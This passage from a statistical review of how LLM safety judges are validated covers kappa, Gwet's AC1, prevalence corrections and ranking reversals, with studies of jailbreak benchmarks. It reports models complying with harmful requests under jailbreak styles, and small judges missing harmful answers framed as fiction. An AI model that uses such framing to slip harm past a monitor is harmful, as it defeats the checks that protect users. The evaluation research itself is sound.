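None of these coefficients shows whether a judge's errors are mostly misses or false alarms. Suppose a second judge had the two error counts reversed, with 43 misses and 3 false alarms, but the same 183 correct flags and 271 correct passes. Swapping *b* and *c* doesn't change phi, kappa or raw agreement. Nor does it change another common summary, F1, which equals 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*). But sensitivity would fall from 98% to 81%, so the judge would miss nearly one in five harmful responses.

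### Raw agreement when harm is rare

Raw agreement is the easiest figure to understand, but it can be higher for a judge that passes everything than for a useful one. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, a judge that passes everything agrees with people on the 950 safe ones, or 95% of the time. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 94% would catch 45 of the 50 harmful outputs and raise 57 false alarms. It would agree with people only 93.8% of the time, so an evaluator choosing by agreement would pick the first judge.

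The table shows how the useful judge would do at three levels of prevalence. Its sensitivity and specificity stay the same throughout.

| | Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful judge | 50% | 92.0% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 94% |
| Useful judge | 5% | 93.8% | 0.56 | 0.93 | 44% |
| Useful judge | 1% | 94.0% | 0.22 | 0.93 | 13% |
| Passes everything | 5% | 95.0% | 0 | 0.95 | undefined |

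### The kappa paradox and Gwet's alternative

Kappa detects the judge that passes everything, but it also falls from 0.84 to 0.22 when nearly all outputs are safe, even though the judge's ability has not changed. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this in 1990 as the paradox of high agreement but low kappa. Two raters who mostly answer "safe" would agree most of the time by chance. This leaves so little room for agreement beyond chance that a few disagreements lower kappa sharply.

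*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports two sets of ratings that matched exactly in 78.6% of cases on one criterion and never differed by more than a point. Yet their weighted kappa was −0.11, which means they agreed less than expected by chance.

Kilem Gwet's coefficient AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement. Gwet reasoned that raters guess only on the cases they find hard, so easy cases should not count as lucky matches. With *q* as the average of the judge's and the humans' flag rates:

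p_e = 2q(1 − q)

Gwet's estimate of chance agreement shrinks as labels become more lopsided, whereas Cohen's grows. For the useful judge at 5% prevalence, Gwet's estimate is 14% and Cohen's is 86%.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are lopsided by design. It prefers raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK, a version of kappa that assumes chance agreement is always 50%. In one set, annotators initially agreed on 49 of 50 items. If one annotator had given the same answer to all 50 items and the other had given that answer to 49, kappa would be 0 despite their single disagreement.

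*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on responses to users showing signs of psychosis, with criteria such as whether the response validates a delusion. Because most verdicts were expected to be negative, it used kappa rather than F1, the opposite choice for the same imbalance. Kappa against the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. On single criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, though some of that range may reflect how common each fault was, not how well the judges recognised it.

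AC1 has a serious defect as a measure of safety judges: it can rank a judge that passes everything above a useful one. In the table above, their scores are 0.95 and 0.93. PABAK has the same defect because it equals twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it always ranks judges in the same order as raw agreement. Both coefficients are reasonable for checking whether two annotators apply a label consistently, but they are poor evidence that a judge can find rare harm.

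The low kappas in the table are also less paradoxical than they look. At 1% prevalence, 87% of the useful judge's flags are false alarms, which anyone reading the flagged outputs will notice. The negative kappa for the legal ratings is consistent with both raters giving nearly everything the same score and never agreeing on the exceptions. But because kappa depends on prevalence, 0.56 on one benchmark and 0.84 on another may describe equally good judges. Sensitivity and specificity avoid both problems. If a single figure is essential, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0 for a judge that passes everything and 0.84 for the useful judge at any prevalence, though it weights the miss rate and the false alarm rate equally.

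Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue for AC2, the version of Gwet's coefficient for graded scores. They had several models rate legal search results and answers from 1 to 4. For GPT-4o, raw agreement with people was 0.56, kappa was 0.35 and quadratically weighted AC2 was 0.78. They describe the 0.78 as superior performance, but a higher value doesn't make AC2 a better coefficient. AC2 also gave partial credit for near misses and the kappa did not, so much of the gap doesn't come from how the two coefficients correct for chance.

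### Agreement and kappa across 21 judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured the gap between raw agreement and kappa in about 541,000 judgments by 21 judges from nine providers. They used three general benchmarks, none of them devoted to safety.

| Benchmark | Items | Average gap (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (preferences between chat answers) | 2,391 | 38.6 | 33.8 to 41.3 |
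| JudgeBench (objectively correct answers) | 350 | 23.7 | 8.1 to 38.5 |
| RewardBench (chosen and rejected answers) | 2,981 | 10.2 | 5.8 to 21.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge on MT-Bench by kappa, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. Chance agreement is lowest when labels are balanced, not higher as they say. With three equally common labels it is one third, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78.

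More likely, the two figures cover different items. The agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Suppose people called a quarter of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly between the two answers, and the judge never declared a tie. The judge could agree with people on 85% of the other comparisons and still have a kappa of 0.42 across all comparisons. So the 38.6-point gap probably combines a correction for chance with many errors on ties, and it shouldn't be read as the amount by which agreement normally overstates a judge's performance.

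Raw agreement can be well above kappa even when the labels are close to evenly split. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a study with 0.80 agreement and a kappa of 0.59 and attributes the difference to one dominant category. But those figures imply a chance agreement of about 51%, which for a yes-or-no verdict means the labels were close to balanced.

RewardBench provides an extreme case of the kappa paradox. Its standard set-up puts the better answer first in every pair, so the correct label never varies and kappa is 0 for every judge, however accurate. When Norman and colleagues randomised the order, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

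They also found that a judge's rank by kappa depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. As in Tiwari's study, repeatability did not indicate quality. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts on every run, with a reliability coefficient of 0.99, but on MT-Bench it changed 19% of them when the two answers were swapped.

Norman and colleagues recommend kappa as the main figure. Kappa improves on raw agreement, but a judge can have a respectable kappa and still never find a violation.

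### The missing compliance class

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) found such a judge. The study combined 100 harmful requests with nine published jailbreak styles to make 900 prompts, and collected responses from two target models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Eight judges from five organisations, all using the same instructions, then classified each response as refusal, evasion (no refusal, but no usable harmful detail either), compliance or gibberish.

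There were no human labels for the full sets. The reference was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which labelled each response three times and took the majority verdict. Bin Safi does not treat it as ground truth. On Gemma's 900 responses, it found 644 refusals, 121 evasions, 128 cases of compliance and 7 of gibberish. The other seven judges compared with it as follows:

| Judge | Agreement with reference | Kappa | Responses labelled compliant | Share of the reference's 128 compliant responses found |
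|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 0.45 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.7% | 0.48 | 8 | 4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% | 0.64 | 51 | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.0% | 0.71 | 67 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.4% | 0.67 | 179 | 91% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.3% | 0.74 | 164 | 93% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 0.75 | 161 | 95% |

Llama 3.1 8B's labels matched the reference on 78% of responses, but it never labelled a response compliant. It labelled 96 of the 128 compliant responses as evasions and the other 32 as refusals. A researcher who used it to test Gemma would have reported an attack success rate of zero.

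The judge's agreement with the reference labels comes mostly from refusals, which are easy to recognise and made up 72% of those labels. Its four-class kappa of 0.45 reflects some skill at telling refusals from everything else. But an attack success rate depends only on whether the model complied. When the four classes are reduced to that distinction, agreement rises to 772 out of 900 (86%), while kappa and sensitivity both fall to 0, meaning the judge correctly identifies none of the compliant responses.

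In the table, Llama 3.3 70B has higher agreement and a higher kappa than Claude Opus 5, but it found only 60 of the 128 compliant responses, while Opus 5 found 117. Opus 5 lost agreement partly by labelling as compliant another 62 responses that are non-compliant according to the reference, which are false alarms only if the reference is right.

The separate human labels suggest that the reference was often wrong. Four volunteers labelled 188 responses sampled from both sets, without seeing any judge's verdict. Reweighted to the full sets, their labels gave compliance rates of 27.1% for Qwen and 28.2% for Gemma. The reference's rates on the same samples were 16.5% and 14.9%. The main annotator also reviewed 39 Qwen responses that had been labelled evasive in the reference, and decided that 13 of them gave the user what they had asked for.

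Some of that difference may arise because the volunteers had to say whether the user got what they wanted, even if the answer was common knowledge, while the judges had to look for specific, actionable harm. The samples are also small, and the 95% interval for Gemma runs from 18.8% to 40.8%. But Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of the sampled responses compliant in either set, so the human labels support the main finding. They also mean that the last column of the table measures how well each judge matches Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than its sensitivity to real harm.

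The failure occurred with several judges and on several sets. Of the 152 Qwen responses that the reference labelled compliant, Llama 3.1 8B detected 8, Gemma 2 9B detected 14 and Qwen3 8B detected 53. The same three judges missed most of the compliant responses in two more sets, one with new requests and one with a third target model. A fourth small judge, Mistral 7B, detected 2 of the 152 Qwen responses and none of the 128 compliant responses from Gemma.

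The judges labeled most of the missed responses as evasion. The instructions describe evasion partly in terms of fiction and general overviews, and several jailbreak styles present harmful answers in those forms. Neither Llama 3.1 8B nor Gemma 2 9B detected any of the 41 compliant responses written as fiction across the two main sets. Bin Safi suspects that small models asked for a one-word label react to the form and overlook the content, but did not test this by changing the instructions. Size alone doesn't explain the failure, since gpt-oss-20b did about as well as the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The study did not test fine-tuned safety classifiers or instructions with only two labels.

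With four classes, the evaluator must also choose where to draw the line between yes and no. On Qwen's responses, the judges' compliance rates ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, while the share of responses they did not call refusals ranged only from 38% to 61%. Validating a judge at one of these lines is only weak evidence that it is valid at the other. When Bin Safi settled some disputed rules after a first round of labelling, the share of responses that Opus 5 did not call refusals rose from 42% to 59%, but its compliance rate stayed at 22%.

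Bin Safi recommends publishing how many responses the judge put in each class, which takes no extra work. A judge that labels 180 responses evasive and none compliant should raise suspicion. A stricter version compares judges. It flags a judge that uses a class at most a third as often as the judge that uses it second most, provided that at least one other judge uses the class for 10% of responses. The comparison includes only judges that do better than always choosing the most common reference label.

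This check catches a judge that ignores a class, but not one that assigns a label the right number of times to the wrong responses. It also doesn't work when compliance is rare. In the main comparison on the third target model's responses, no judge labelled more than 8.6% of them compliant, so the check did not apply, even though Llama 3.1 8B had found only 2 of the 41 responses that the reference labelled compliant.

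### When the judge declines to decide

A two-by-two table has no cell for an output that the judge refuses to read or marks "cannot assess". In Rao and Callison-Burch's example of 100 items, the three ways of treating such cases gave different accuracies because each estimates a different quantity.

Leaving out undecided cases estimates how well the judge does on the cases that both it and the humans decided. This equals its performance on the whole benchmark only if declining is unrelated to whether the judge's verdict would have been right. Counting undecided cases as "no" estimates the performance of the judge together with a rule for handling them. Keeping them as a third class also measures whether the judge and the humans agree on which cases are undecidable. In the same example, kappa is 0.42 when undecided cases are left out, 0.39 when they count as "no", and 0.37 when they are a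 third class.

With a third class, the five coefficients are also no longer equal. Pearson's *r* requires a numerical value for "cannot assess", and no value is correct. If "cannot assess" is scored halfway between "yes" and "no", Spearman's ρ will generally differ from *r*, because ranking now does more than replace two values with two others.

The differences can be much larger in safety work, where refusals may cluster on the most harmful material. Suppose the useful judge from earlier grades 1,000 outputs, 50 of them harmful, and returns a refusal instead of a verdict on 20 of the 45 harmful outputs it would otherwise have flagged.

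| Treatment of the 20 outputs | Sensitivity | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 25/30 = 83% | 93.7% |
| Counted as "safe" | 25/50 = 50% | 91.8% |
| Counted as "unsafe" | 25 + 20 of 50 = 90% | 93.8% |

The right sensitivity depends on how the judge is used. The 50% applies to a benchmark that counts only explicit flags as violations, and the 90% applies to a filter that also blocks outputs that get no verdict. That filter would raise more false alarms if some safe outputs also got no verdict. An evaluator who deletes the rows with no verdict gets 83%, which describes neither use. Raw agreement is nearly the same in all three cases.

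Automatic labels can also inflate agreement. In Bin Safi's set from the third target model, 123 of the 900 responses had no visible answer, and a fixed rule labelled them refusals for every judge. Those guaranteed matches helped one weak judge pass the minimum standard for agreement, which it failed on the other three sets.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting coverage, the share of cases the judge decided, alongside its accuracy on those cases. A single coverage figure is not enough for a safety judge. In the example above, the judge decided 98% of all outputs but only 60% of the harmful ones.

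## What do judge errors do to a benchmark's violation rates and rankings?

A published violation rate counts the harmful outputs that the judge caught together with the harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports both error rates for a real safety judge. The benchmark sends 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first as written and then reworded with known jailbreak methods. A group of language models acts as the judge, deciding whether each response treats the harm as acceptable and whether it gives usable help. This judge passed 16.4% of the responses that humans labeled as violating and flagged 37.9% of those they labeled as non-violating.

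Suppose the judge made errors at those rates on two models, one with a true violation rate of 5% and one with 20%:

0.05 × 0.836 + 0.95 × 0.379 = 40.2%

0.20 × 0.836 + 0.80 × 0.379 = 47.0%

If the judge has the same error rates for both models, a 15-point gap shrinks to about 7 points, and nine in ten of the safer model's flagged outputs are harmless.

Rearranging the formula shows why the gap shrinks. Here J is Youden's index, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1:

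observed rate = (1 − specificity) + J × prevalence

For this judge, J is 0.457. A perfectly safe model would have an observed violation rate of 37.9%, and each percentage point increase in the true rate would raise the observed rate by less than half a point. The observed rate is too high for models whose true rate is below about 70% and too low for those above it.

Maple and colleagues tuned the judge to miss little harm, accepting more false alarms. The reason, according to *AILuminate* (2025), a paper on MLCommons' earlier safety benchmark, is that most of the tested models rarely produce unsafe responses, so the judge has to catch the few that occur. This tuning makes sense for a filter, but it is a poor way to estimate a violation rate. When 5% of responses are unsafe, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point raises the observed violation rate by 0.95 points, while raising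 the miss rate by one point lowers it by only 0.05.

### A conflict in the MLCommons figures

The observed rate is a weighted average of the judge's sensitivity and its false alarm rate, so with the published error rates it must lie between 37.9% and 83.6%. But Maple and colleagues report unsafe-response rates of 11.08% for the plain requests and 18.65% for the jailbreaks, so the published error rates can't both have held when the benchmark was run.

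The error rates come from a separate set of 859 responses from 12 models to 15 requests under ten attacks. The benchmark used different requests and included attacks missing from that set. It may also have produced more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Whatever the reason, the judge must have raised far fewer false alarms on the benchmark than on that set, missed far more harm, or both.

This leaves the true rates very uncertain. Even if the sensitivity of 83.6% carried over, the true rate under attack could be anywhere from 0% (if every flag was a false alarm) to 22% (if none was). Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise.

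### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If an evaluator knows the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for prevalence. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978:

prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second model above, this gives (0.470 + 0.621 − 1)/0.457, or 20%. For the benchmark's actual rate under attack, it gives −42%, an impossible rate that reflects the same conflict.

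In practice the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges and give its approximate variance:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

Here p is the observed rate among *n* judged outputs, π is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of outputs that people labelled safe and unsafe. Judging more outputs shrinks only the first term. Because the whole sum is divided by J², the standard error grows as 1/J. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge flags safe and unsafe outputs equally often, so J is zero and the correction is undefined.

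With few labels, the correction can give impossible results even if J is fairly high. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity in one data set from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The judge in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which decided whether items from different peer reviews were similar, was much better than the MLCommons judge, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Correction would still lower an observed rate of 5% to about 2%, and the size of that change depends on three false alarms among 94 labelled pairs.

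The correction also can't recover harm that a judge never flags. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge found no defects in a batch of conversations with transaction-handling agents, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected rate was zero or less. It would also be zero or less for the judge in Bin Safi's study that never labelled any of one target model's responses compliant.

### Prediction-powered inference

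Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids dividing by J. It corrects the judge's rate by its average error on a random subset. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and the true violation rate is 20%. Typical results would be:

1. The judge labels all 20,000 outputs and flags 26% of them.
2. People label a random 200 of those outputs and find 40 unsafe.
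3. On the same 200 outputs, the judge misses 4 of the unsafe ones and flags 16 of the safe ones. It therefore flags 52, which is 12 too many, or 6 percentage points.
4. The evaluator subtracts 6 points from 26% and gets 20%.

As a formula:

estimate = judge's rate on all outputs − average of (judge − human) in the labelled subset

The quantity subtracted is the systematic bias that Bland and Altman calculate, so the method also works for average scores on a 1–10 scale.

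A refinement called PPI++ lets the evaluator give less weight to a poor judge:

estimate = human rate in subset + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in subset)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the best value. When the judge has labelled far more outputs than people have, it is close to the slope of the line that predicts human labels from judge labels. The variance is then approximately:

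variance = (variance from the human labels alone) × (1 − r²)

Here *r* is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. This is a proper use of correlation, because the evaluator can calculate from it how many human labels the judge saves. A judge with a correlation of 0.9 reduces the number needed for a given precision by 81%, and one with 0.5 reduces it by 25%. But people still have to label a random sample of the benchmark's own outputs, since the correction is calculated from those labels.

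The table shows approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, when the true rate is 20%, people label 200 random outputs, and the judge labels so many outputs that its sample adds no noticeable uncertainty.

| Sensitivity and specificity (both) | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | ±3.4 | ±3.1 | ±2.9 | ±5.5 |
| 90% | ±5.2 | ±4.3 | ±3.8 | ±5.5 |
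| 80% | ±9.2 | ±6.0 | ±4.8 | ±5.5 |
| 70% | ±15.9 | ±7.2 | ±5.2 | ±5.5 |
| 60% | ±33.9 | ±8.1 | ±5.5 | ±5.5 |

If a judge is only 80% accurate, human labels alone give a better estimate than Rogan–Gladen or ordinary PPI. The judge must be more accurate when harm is rare. At a true harm rate of 5%, by Lee and colleagues' formula, it needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 96% before Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone.

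Unlike PPI, Rogan–Gladen allows the labelled outputs to have a different prevalence from the benchmark. Suppose the evaluator tests the 90% judge on a set that is half unsafe. Its misses and false alarms cancel, so its average error is zero. PPI would then leave the benchmark's 26% uncorrected, while Rogan–Gladen would still return 20%. When Lee and colleagues changed the prevalence in the labelled set in simulations but kept the judge's error rates fixed, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. Rogan–Gladen fails if the error rates themselves change, as they seem to have done between the MLCommons validation set and the benchmark.

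### Corrections tested on real judges

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They treated the votes as the truth, used 10% of them to estimate the judge's error rates, and corrected the judge's win rates for six models. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average bias for every model, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But when they compared seven judges on votes involving one of the models, none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat an estimate from human votes alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another test of chat answers.

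Chen and colleagues compared the methods on the same platform, using two judges and three pairs of models. They used 10% of the votes for the correction, or 41 to 49 votes per pair. In three of the six combinations of judge and pair, the 90% interval calculated from the raw judge labels never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits. The corrected intervals did, but their average widths were 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, and an interval 0.96 wide covers almost every possible win rate.

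PPI++ is clearly the best of the three methods here, but the judges contributed little because their J values were only 0.14 to 0.46. Without any judge, the usual formula gives an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide from 41 to 49 human votes.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to make better use of a small set of human labels. They estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This can introduce a small bias but reduces random error. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when there were the fewest human labels.

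### When a ranking survives judge errors

A defender of correlation can accept all of this and reply that many benchmarks only need to put models in the right order, which a judge that is equally lenient with every model can still do. The algebra supports this. When models A and B share the same error rates, the false alarm rate cancels out of the difference:

observed A − observed B = J × (true A − true B)

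If J is positive, the model with the higher true rate also has the higher expected observed rate. A correlation between rankings is then relevant evidence, and the judge's absolute bias doesn't matter.

Even in this ideal case, the smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. Distinguishing true rates of 5% and 20% takes about 11 times as many outputs with a judge that has the MLCommons error rates as with a perfect judge. Generating and judging more outputs is cheap, but it's hard to get many more independent ones from a benchmark with 264 requests.

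Maple and colleagues consider their judge stable enough for relative grades because comparing every model with a fixed reference model should cancel some of the error common to all models. They add that errors may differ between models, attacks and types of harm, and so may not cancel.

The relative grades also have a problem because they depend on the *ratio* of a model's violation rate to the reference model's, and a false alarm rate common to all models doesn't cancel from a ratio as it does from a difference. A ratio of at most 0.5 earns "Very Good", below 1.5 "Good", below 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". The top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute limit of 0.1%. If the reference model has a true violation rate of 5%, a model with a true rate of 20% should be graded "Poor". With the published error rates, the observed rates would be 40.2% for the reference and 47.0% for the model, a ratio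 of 1.17, which earns "Good".

With those error rates, almost any model would be graded "Good". A perfectly safe model would have a ratio of 0.94, and a model would need a true violation rate of about 49% to drop to "Fair". No model could be graded "Poor", since even one that always violated would have a ratio of only 2.08. The false alarm rate on the benchmark itself was probably lower, so the real grades are presumably less compressed, but any false alarms push the ratios towards 1.

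The benchmark's other main measure, the Resilience Gap, is the unsafe-response rate under attack minus the rate for the plain requests. False alarms cancel out in this subtraction only if the judge makes them equally often in both conditions, and Maple and colleagues report that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge. Three of the eight models had lower unsafe-response rates under attack than on the plain requests. Maple and colleagues consider judge error as one possible explanation, but they can't separate it from the others with their data.

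### How unequal errors reverse a ranking

The defence that judge errors preserve rankings fails when the judge's error rates differ between models. In this example, the judge has the MLCommons error rates on model B but a slightly higher false-alarm rate on model A, perhaps because A's refusals include long explanations.

| | True rate | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
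| Model A | 10% | 83.6% | 42.0% | 46.2% |
| Model B | 15% | 83.6% | 37.9% | 44.8% |

Model A is safer but looks more dangerous. The difference in observed rates has two parts:

observed A − observed B = J_B × (true A − true B) + D

D is the gap that the judge would produce if both models had A's true rate. Here the first part, the shrunken true gap, is 0.457 × (−5), or −2.3 points, and D is 0.90 × 4.1, or +3.7 points. The order reverses whenever D has the opposite sign to the shrunken true gap and is larger in size. With this judge, a false alarm rate of 40.5% for model A would be enough to reverse the order.

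*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal like this with real models, although the judges were grading answers to biology questions, not judging harm. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53).

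Applying one Rogan–Gladen correction to both models made the mistake worse, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. A shared correction can't repair a reversed ranking because it only divides the raw gap by J. For example, dividing the raw gap of 12.7 points by Qwen's J of 0.38 gives about 33. When Fiedler estimated error rates separately for each model, the Rogan–Gladen intervals became too wide to use. PPI++, also with separate labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

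Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference in J between models and its confidence interval. A difference in J is a useful warning, but a judge can have the same J on two models and different error rates. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% on one model, and 70% and 90% on the other, has a J of 0.6 on both. If both models had a true violation rate of 10%, their observed rates would be 36% and 16%. Evaluators should therefore also compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately across models.

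*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives an example from jailbreak testing, where evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the responses the attack produces. An attack that makes more attempts is therefore more likely to trigger a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, an attack that produces 20 harmless responses has a 64% chance of being counted as successful.

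In one comparison, the attack with the highest raw success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They multiplied each raw rate by the judge's positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct. This removes false alarms but does not add the harm the judge missed, so the corrected ranking may also be wrong. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

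Correcting each model's results doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking, because the corrected rates are still uncertain. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used prediction-powered inference (PPI) to rank models with human-verified labels for 5% of the items. On a set of science questions, the Spearman correlation with the true ranking was 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.89. Researchers can also focus labelling on the comparisons that matter most. Choosing which pair of models to label next based on earlier results would invalidate the intervals from standard PPI, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to handle this.

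### A correlation over four models

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models describe scientific figures. GPT-4o scored the descriptions from 0 to 100. To validate GPT-4o's scores, annotators scored 120 descriptions from four of the models. The human and GPT-4o rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.80, which the paper calls strong agreement.

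On average, the judge scored the descriptions 15.0 points lower than people did, but the gap ranged from 9.4 points for Gemma 3 27B to 25.6 for GPT-5.2. Using the judge's scores therefore shifts the comparison between those two models by 16.2 points in Gemma's favour. A difference in bias that large could reverse the order of any two models that people scored less than 16.2 points apart.

Two neighbouring models swapped places in the ranking, although Oamen and colleagues conclude that these offsets do not change it. They report a Spearman's ρ of 0.80. With four models and no ties, ρ = 1 − Σd²/10, so Σd² is 2, which is possible only with a single swap between neighbours.

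A correlation of 0.80 over four models is also weak evidence that the judge can rank models at all. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders. One order matches the human ranking exactly, which gives a correlation of 1, and three differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, which gives 0.80. A judge that ordered the models at random would therefore reach 0.80 or higher one time in six, and a perfect correlation one time in 24.

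## Does a judge that agrees overall agree for every model, attack type and language?

A validation sample usually mixes outputs from several target models, attacks and languages, and the published agreement averages over all of them. A judge that fails on a small group can still have an excellent average. In this invented sample of 500 outputs, the judge works well in English and badly in Swahili:

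| | Outputs | Raw agreement | Harmful outputs | Harmful outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 450 | 96% | 150 | 144 (96%) |
| Swahili | 50 | 68% | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| All | 500 | 93% | 170 | 149 (88%) |

Kappa is 0.85 across all 500 outputs, but the judge would miss three quarters of a Swahili-language chatbot's violations.

### Simpson's paradox

Differences between groups can also produce a correlation that exists in none of them. Suppose people and a judge each score four responses from two models:

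| | Human scores | Judge scores | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 0 |
| Model B | 7, 7, 9, 9 | 7, 9, 7, 9 | 0 |
| Both models | all eight | all eight | 0.90 |

With groups of equal size, the pooled covariance is the average covariance within the groups plus the covariance of the group averages. Here the first part is zero. Each model's average is 3 points from the overall average of 5 in both the human and the judge scores, so the second part is 3 × 3 = 9. Each set of scores has a variance of 10, with 9 from differences between the models and 1 from differences within them, so r = 9/10. A judge could reach this correlation by recognising model B's writing style and giving all its responses high scores, whatever they said.

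Simpson's paradox occurs when an association within groups disappears or reverses in the pooled data, or when an association appears only in the pooled data. As an example of a reversal, suppose people score three of model A's responses 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 7, 8 and 9. People score three of model B's responses 7, 8 and 9, and the judge scores them 2, 3 and 4. The correlation between human and judge scores is 1 within each model and −0.81 overall.

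The Bloom validation could have this problem, because its 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours. If the target models showed some behaviours strongly and others hardly at all, part of the correlation of 0.86 comes from differences between behaviours. An evaluator can check this by subtracting each behaviour's average from the human and judge scores and correlating what remains, though the result would be very rough with so few transcripts per behaviour.

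A low correlation within a group can also come from range restriction, when the group's true scores hardly vary. The size of the judge's errors in each group helps to distinguish range restriction from a judge that is less accurate on that group.

### The "Coin Flip" audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, from March 2026, tests whether safety judges stay reliable across models and attacks. The researchers sent 100 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used set, to Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen3 32B. They used five methods, although the paper gives the number as four. One repeats the plain request. Two add machine-optimised text to it, one of them guided by a judge's feedback. The fourth tries many slight variations of the request, and the fifth uses a second language model to rewrite it.

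People then scored 6,642 responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. The labels measure willingness to comply, so a response could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work in practice.

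The audit compared four judges with these labels: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. For the main comparison, the researchers kept 2,746 responses, half of them harmful within each pairing of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy also varied by pairing. On plain requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama's responses and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

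A badly placed threshold could cause low accuracy, so the researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. For JailJudge on Llama's responses, the AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no threshold could have made the judge accurate.

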